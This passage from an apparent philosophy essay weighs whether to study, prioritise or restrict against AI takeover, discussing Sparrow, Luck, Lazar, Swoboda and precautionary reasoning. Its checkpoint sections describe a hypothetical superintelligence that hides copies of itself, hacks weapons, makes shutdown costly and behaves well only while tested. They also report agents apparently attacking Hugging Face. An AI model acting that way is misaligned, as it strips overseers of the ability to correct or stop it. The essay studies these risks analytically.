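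Sparrow argues that even if a friendly superintelligence asked people what they wanted and then did it, as a good civil service does, they would also have to be able to stop it if its reasons didn't convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it would defeat any such attempt. He also argues that the system would have to be unable to act against us, so a promise that it will never want to harm us isn't enough. If designers fixed its aims permanently to ensure this, they might make a mistaken idea of our interests permanent too.

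Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that this argument also applies to a perfectly good God, who could interfere in our choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would like such a God to exist therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that technology makes humanity decadent and fearful, and that we decide to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. He compares a future in which our AI cannot act against our interests, and we succeed, with one in which it can, and it stops us. Luck thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates us. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children could not otherwise get adequate care and intimacy.

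Luck's example shows that it can be good for someone to have the power to prevent an atrocity, but not that the same agent should control everything else. A constitutional court can block a government's worst plans without running the schools. The comparison with parents is also weak, because their power fades as children grow up, and good parents help it to fade. Luck accepts that adults are different from children, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. Unlike God, a superintelligence would be built by people, and a company that builds one might be imposing a ruler on its neighbours in a way that someone who hopes that God exists is not.

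It seems best to regard domination as a serious disadvantage that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Even Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets.

These arguments are a good reason to study AI takeover. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that philosophers are often poorly placed to say how likely takeover is, but better placed to say what it means for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it. Such work can be useful however likely takeover is, but its usefulness doesn't justify making takeover a priority, because that depends partly on the probability.

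Luck describes a way it could still justify restrictions. We board aeroplanes although they might crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the *best* we could hope for were a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home without needing to know the odds. Similarly, if even the best result of building a superintelligence would be worse than not building one, we could decide against it without knowing any probabilities. Sparrow reasons somewhat like this when he concludes that a real risk of superintelligence would give us strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

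The argument is valid, but its premise is very demanding. Research might produce useful systems that never become superintelligent, or a superintelligence that people can shut down. Not building AI might also be worse than it looks, if only AI could prevent some other disaster. If building AI has even one possible outcome better than not building it, the decision again depends on how likely each outcome is.

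### Precaution and the opposite dangers

Hansson's tests for mere possibility arguments are a fair way to decide whether precaution supports restrictions. The argument about AI takeover passes the test of alternative causes, because AI cannot take over if nobody builds it. The test of alternative effects, in which we look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important, is much harder to pass.

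One opposite danger is losing the benefits of advanced AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider what governments should want if superintelligence arrives this century. They call its arrival an assumption and invite doubtful readers to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. They suggest superintelligence might soon lead to technology that frees people from ageing. Whether superintelligence arrives in time could then matter a good deal to someone who cares greatly about her own or her family's survival. They also think the risk of AI destroying humanity would not be very small.

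We can use invented figures to compare the danger of delaying advanced AI with the danger of a takeover. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, and that a takeover would kill all eight billion of us. A year's delay would then lose 30 million lives, and would have to lower the probability of takeover by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many. If there were only a 10% chance that AI would prevent those deaths, 0.04 points would be enough. But nobody knows the real figures, and an end to ageing is about as speculative as a takeover. If we can say only that each might happen, the arguments cancel out.

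People who delay a benefit can usually still have it later, but nobody can undo a takeover. This is a reason to prefer delay to haste when the evidence is balanced, though not a reason for a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits for ever.

The other danger on the opposite side is that a few people would gain too much power. Somebody has to enforce a ban, and if only one government or company is allowed to run the most advanced AI, it could dominate everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if a catastrophe threatened. That might mean centralising control of a dangerous technology, or monitoring people closely enough to catch anyone who tried to misuse it. Someone who objected to the kindly takeover because nobody could remove the ruler should object to this too,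 since the objection applies equally to a human ruler.

However, power could also become concentrated without any restrictions, so the danger of tyranny counts against having none as well as against badly designed ones. Lazar expects AI agents to concentrate power simply because large technology platforms already dominate the economy in which companies will release them. *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a set of slides on his research, lists a world dominated by AI-enabled authoritarianism among the possible outcomes by the end of the 2030s. He also thinks AI may be our best hope of escaping the present decline of liberal institutions.

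As with nanotechnology, precaution supports narrow restrictions much better than broad ones. Governments could keep AI systems away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Companies could forbid their systems to edit the logs of their own actions, and have outsiders check that a system is isolated before its hacking ability is tested. These measures give up very little, put nobody in charge of the world, and would reduce misuse and accidents even if takeover were impossible. Justifying a worldwide halt to advanced AI by precaution would require showing that takeover is more plausible than the loss of great benefits, and that the people enforcing the halt would not become a danger themselves. The incidents of 2026 make takeover somewhat more than a mere possibility, but they do not establish whether it is more plausible than the loss of those benefits.

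Precaution also supports studying AI takeover, provided that the study is safe. The attack on Hugging Face during a test shows that people cannot take that safety for granted. Precaution gives little reason to prioritise AI takeover over engineered pandemics or nuclear war, because these also threaten grave and irreversible harm and a precautionary rule does not rank such threats.

### Lazar's case for starting early

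The remaining defence is that people can shape a technology most easily while it is new. In the 2025 essay, Lazar gives the fullest version of it for AI. He thinks anticipatory ethics is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes vary greatly, from very good to very bad.
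4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

For condition 1, he points out that in mid-2022 a program might beat anyone at Go but fail if the board changed slightly. A few years later, general-purpose models could produce almost any kind of content that a talented person could. Language models had also seemed to have two built-in limits. They used the same amount of computation on every piece of text, however hard the problem, and they tended to continue a line of thought after it had gone wrong. Newer "reasoning" models can spend longer on difficult steps and abandon an approach that isn't working.

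Lazar admits that condition 2 is contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that new technologies take a long time to reach people, but Lazar replies that software can spread much faster than most inventions. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their search method from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, an advance in predicting which advertisements people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of its presentation at a conference.

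For condition 3, he mentions a tenfold rise in economic growth, drastic changes to work, and computer networks that nobody can defend. For condition 4, he contrasts AI with medicine, where ethicists can advise on whether to allow a treatment but cannot adjust its side effects. AI developers decide how their systems behave, and ethicists can influence those decisions. He wants ethicists to propose good uses as well as warn about bad ones, and complains that academic reviewers are much more tolerant of speculation about harm.

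Conditions 1 and 3 clearly hold for takeover. Condition 2 may matter less than Lazar thinks, because a system can do harm before anybody releases it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Condition 4 is the doubtful one. People can isolate, monitor and test today's systems, but nobody has a convincing plan for giving dependable aims to a system far more capable than we are.

### The technological horizon

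Lazar accepts that nobody can foresee everything a technology will do, so he limits anticipatory ethics to the technological horizon, or what we can reasonably understand from present AI and present institutions. Both are needed. If we imagine an AI system unrelated to today's, almost anything could follow, and we could influence it only by stopping research. If we also imagine a completely different society, we have even less to reason from.

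Within this horizon, he asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems appeared in something like today's society, rather than what AI will do to the world. His expectation that AI agents will concentrate power in large platforms, for example, identifies a pressure that people can resist, rather than predicting that the platforms will win.

This is how he replies to the charge of *technological determinism*, the mistake of inferring a technology's social effects from its internal properties alone. He thinks much of the theory of existential risk from AI makes this mistake. Some people in that field believe that unless a profound discovery comes first, a superintelligence would end human life whatever the world was like when it arrived. People made a similar mistake when they predicted that the internet would inevitably trap everyone in an echo chamber.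 But the criticism does not apply to every argument about takeover. Carlsmith's, for example, includes the incentives to build dangerous systems and people's attempts to correct them.

Lazar also briefly answers the complaints about hype and distraction. He says that describing what would follow *if* a system had certain abilities cannot plausibly add to hype, and that shouting "hype" does not answer progress that researchers have already demonstrated. The first point is too quick, because other people may repeat the claim without the "if", as Nordmann feared. His reply about distraction is stronger. He says that whether attention to one problem takes it from another is a question for evidence. The survey experiments have so far found little sign of this in individuals. Lazar adds that future harms might be worse than present ones, and that people can find out only by investigating them.

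### Is transformative AI within the horizon?

Lazar's main example, the AI agent, is a modest extension of today's products. Takeover generally requires something closer to what he calls *transformative AI*, which would quickly and radically change nearly every part of society and have abilities that we cannot anticipate in detail. He compares predicting its effects to predicting what would happen if someone asked a genie for infinite wishes. He thinks ethics beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, so he has to decide on which side of it transformative AI lies. That depends on two questions:

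- Will it come from systems relevantly like those we have now?
- Will the rest of the world look more or less as it does now when it arrives?

He answers yes to both. He sees a real prospect of transformative AI within ten years. If it comes that soon, he expects it to resemble present systems at least as much as the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 resembles GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Today's leading companies would probably build it, and society's main institutions would still be in place. He says that if someone answers no to both, anticipatory ethics for transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

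Both answers depend heavily on the date. A system built in 2030 would probably resemble today's, but one built in 2090 might not. This helps Lazar's case, because the work is most feasible if transformative AI arrives early, which is also when it is most urgent. But the second answer covers only the beginning of a takeover. We can ask how AI agents might get passwords, money or computing power in a world of ordinary banks and companies. Once they had taken control, that world would no longer exist, and most of what we said about the following century would be guesswork.

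Lazar describes three ways of studying transformative AI, from the most cautious to the most ambitious:

1. **Criticise somebody's existing vision.** An ethicist takes a company's stated aim and works out what it implies, as Lazar does when he asks how the public would control a safe superintelligence. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. They warn that the public may lose its chance to shape that goal if it does not act now.
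2. **Find out which of our theories would fail.** Moral and political theories mostly assume that persons have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. A software agent might be able to copy itself or merge with another. If such agents were persons, "one person, one vote" would let one of them win an election by making a million copies.
3. **Construct an ethics for the new world.** Lazar thinks this is more justified if the ethicist explains step by step how present society would turn into the new one than if she simply imagines the result.

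The first way suits the question of restrictions best, because the companies' ambitions already exist and we can judge them by present values. Nordmann recommended much the same treatment for promises about nanotechnology. But a company's vision rarely includes a takeover, so anyone who wants to know how one might happen has to attempt the third way. Other people can then check each step of the resulting account.

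### Waiting for better evidence

Lazar also states the case for waiting. Speculation beyond the horizon seldom recommends a particular action, and if better evidence will arrive before we must decide, it will make the speculation largely redundant, even if the speculation was correct. He answers that people can prepare something like standard operating procedures and adapt them at short notice once they know more.

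The case for waiting depends on how long people need to respond, as it does with replacing encryption before quantum computers arrive. If clear evidence of danger appears three years before a takeover becomes possible, governments can wait for it if they need one year to agree on inspections, but not if they need five. The evidence might also never become clear, because a system that could detect when people were testing it could behave well until they stopped. Waiting therefore makes the most sense for expensive restrictions that governments could impose quickly. It makes little sense for research, because research is needed to produce the evidence.

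A related argument is that people will have many later chances to stop a takeover. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid a malevolent, all-powerful computer by not building one. Blake Richards and co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have reason to preserve them until the whole economy ran without human labour. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice a hostile AI and switch it off.

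Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument about five checkpoints. On this argument, people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. If they can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent the catastrophe.

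Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. It could also make itself so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They think the decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers understand little of how their models work, and competition rewards companies that play down risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

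In arguing against the later checkpoints, they assume a system that is better than people at nearly everything, and they say little about the world it would face. A system that was only very good at hacking might fail to keep its copies running on other people's computers. If AI improves gradually, switching it off may still work for a long time. The record on earlier decisions has also changed since they wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. But the companies paused separately and largely after accidents, which falls short of an agreement that would hold despite competition.

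Having several checkpoints is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one mistaken belief, such as that the system is harmless, could lead people to miss the danger at all of them. They would miss it at all five only about 3% of the time if they had an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each. The answer to Schmidt's question is also uncomfortable, since OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The argument is a fair reason to postpone the most expensive restrictions but a poor reason to postpone study, because people have to know what to look for when they reach a checkpoint.

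### Rules for responsible speculation

Bareis and colleagues, who were very critical of the academic literature on existential risk, do not want to end speculation. They think it stimulates the imagination and helps people escape fixed habits of thought. But they point out that it affects policy, uses up attention and can serve powerful companies, and so they propose questions to ask about any such scenario:

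- Does the author infer general ability from games and benchmarks, or describe machines as if they were people?
- Does the subject change from AI to "general" AI or superintelligence without a clear definition?
- Does the author simply assume that more computing power will produce consciousness or superhuman ability?
- Does the author present the risk as something one can calculate, or rely on images of rupture and acceleration?
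- Does the scenario say who owns the technology, what it runs on and who regulates it?
- Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from the attention?

They want speculation to start from strong premises about the actual world, such as competition over chips, financial bubbles and the cost of climate change. This resembles Lazar's second constraint, that we should hold present institutions fairly fixed. But they go further than he does in recommending a turn from the worst possible outcomes to how society uses AI now. An ethicist could follow all their rules and still conclude that the worst outcome deserves some study.

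The rule about probabilities needs some care, because anyone who wants to give takeover priority, or to restrict people a great deal because of it, has to say roughly how likely it is. Ideally they would give a range and their reasons for it, since Bareis and colleagues are right that a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. The question about who gains is useful mainly for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as a company's report about its own unreleased model, which deserves suspicion. It matters less for a philosophical argument, because anyone can examine the steps, whoever paid for the work.

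The table gives the condition on which each defence would justify each kind of response to AI takeover.

| Defence | Studying takeover | Giving it priority | Restricting conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matters more than likelihood | Yes, if the probability is not negligible | Only if the work would do more good than the same effort elsewhere | Only if it prevents more expected harm than it causes and violates no important rights |
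| Imagined cases clarify values | Yes, even if takeover is impossible | No, without separate evidence that takeover is likely enough | Only if even the best result of building such AI is worse than not building it |
| Precaution | Yes, if someone can describe a credible mechanism and the study is safe | Only if a comparison with other catastrophes favours it | Narrow limits, if people lose little by them; broad limits, only if takeover is more plausible than the opposite dangers |
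| Early influence | Yes, if the AI and the world around it will resemble today's | Only if a chance to influence the outcome will soon disappear and others are neglecting it | Only if waiting for better evidence would leave too little time to act |
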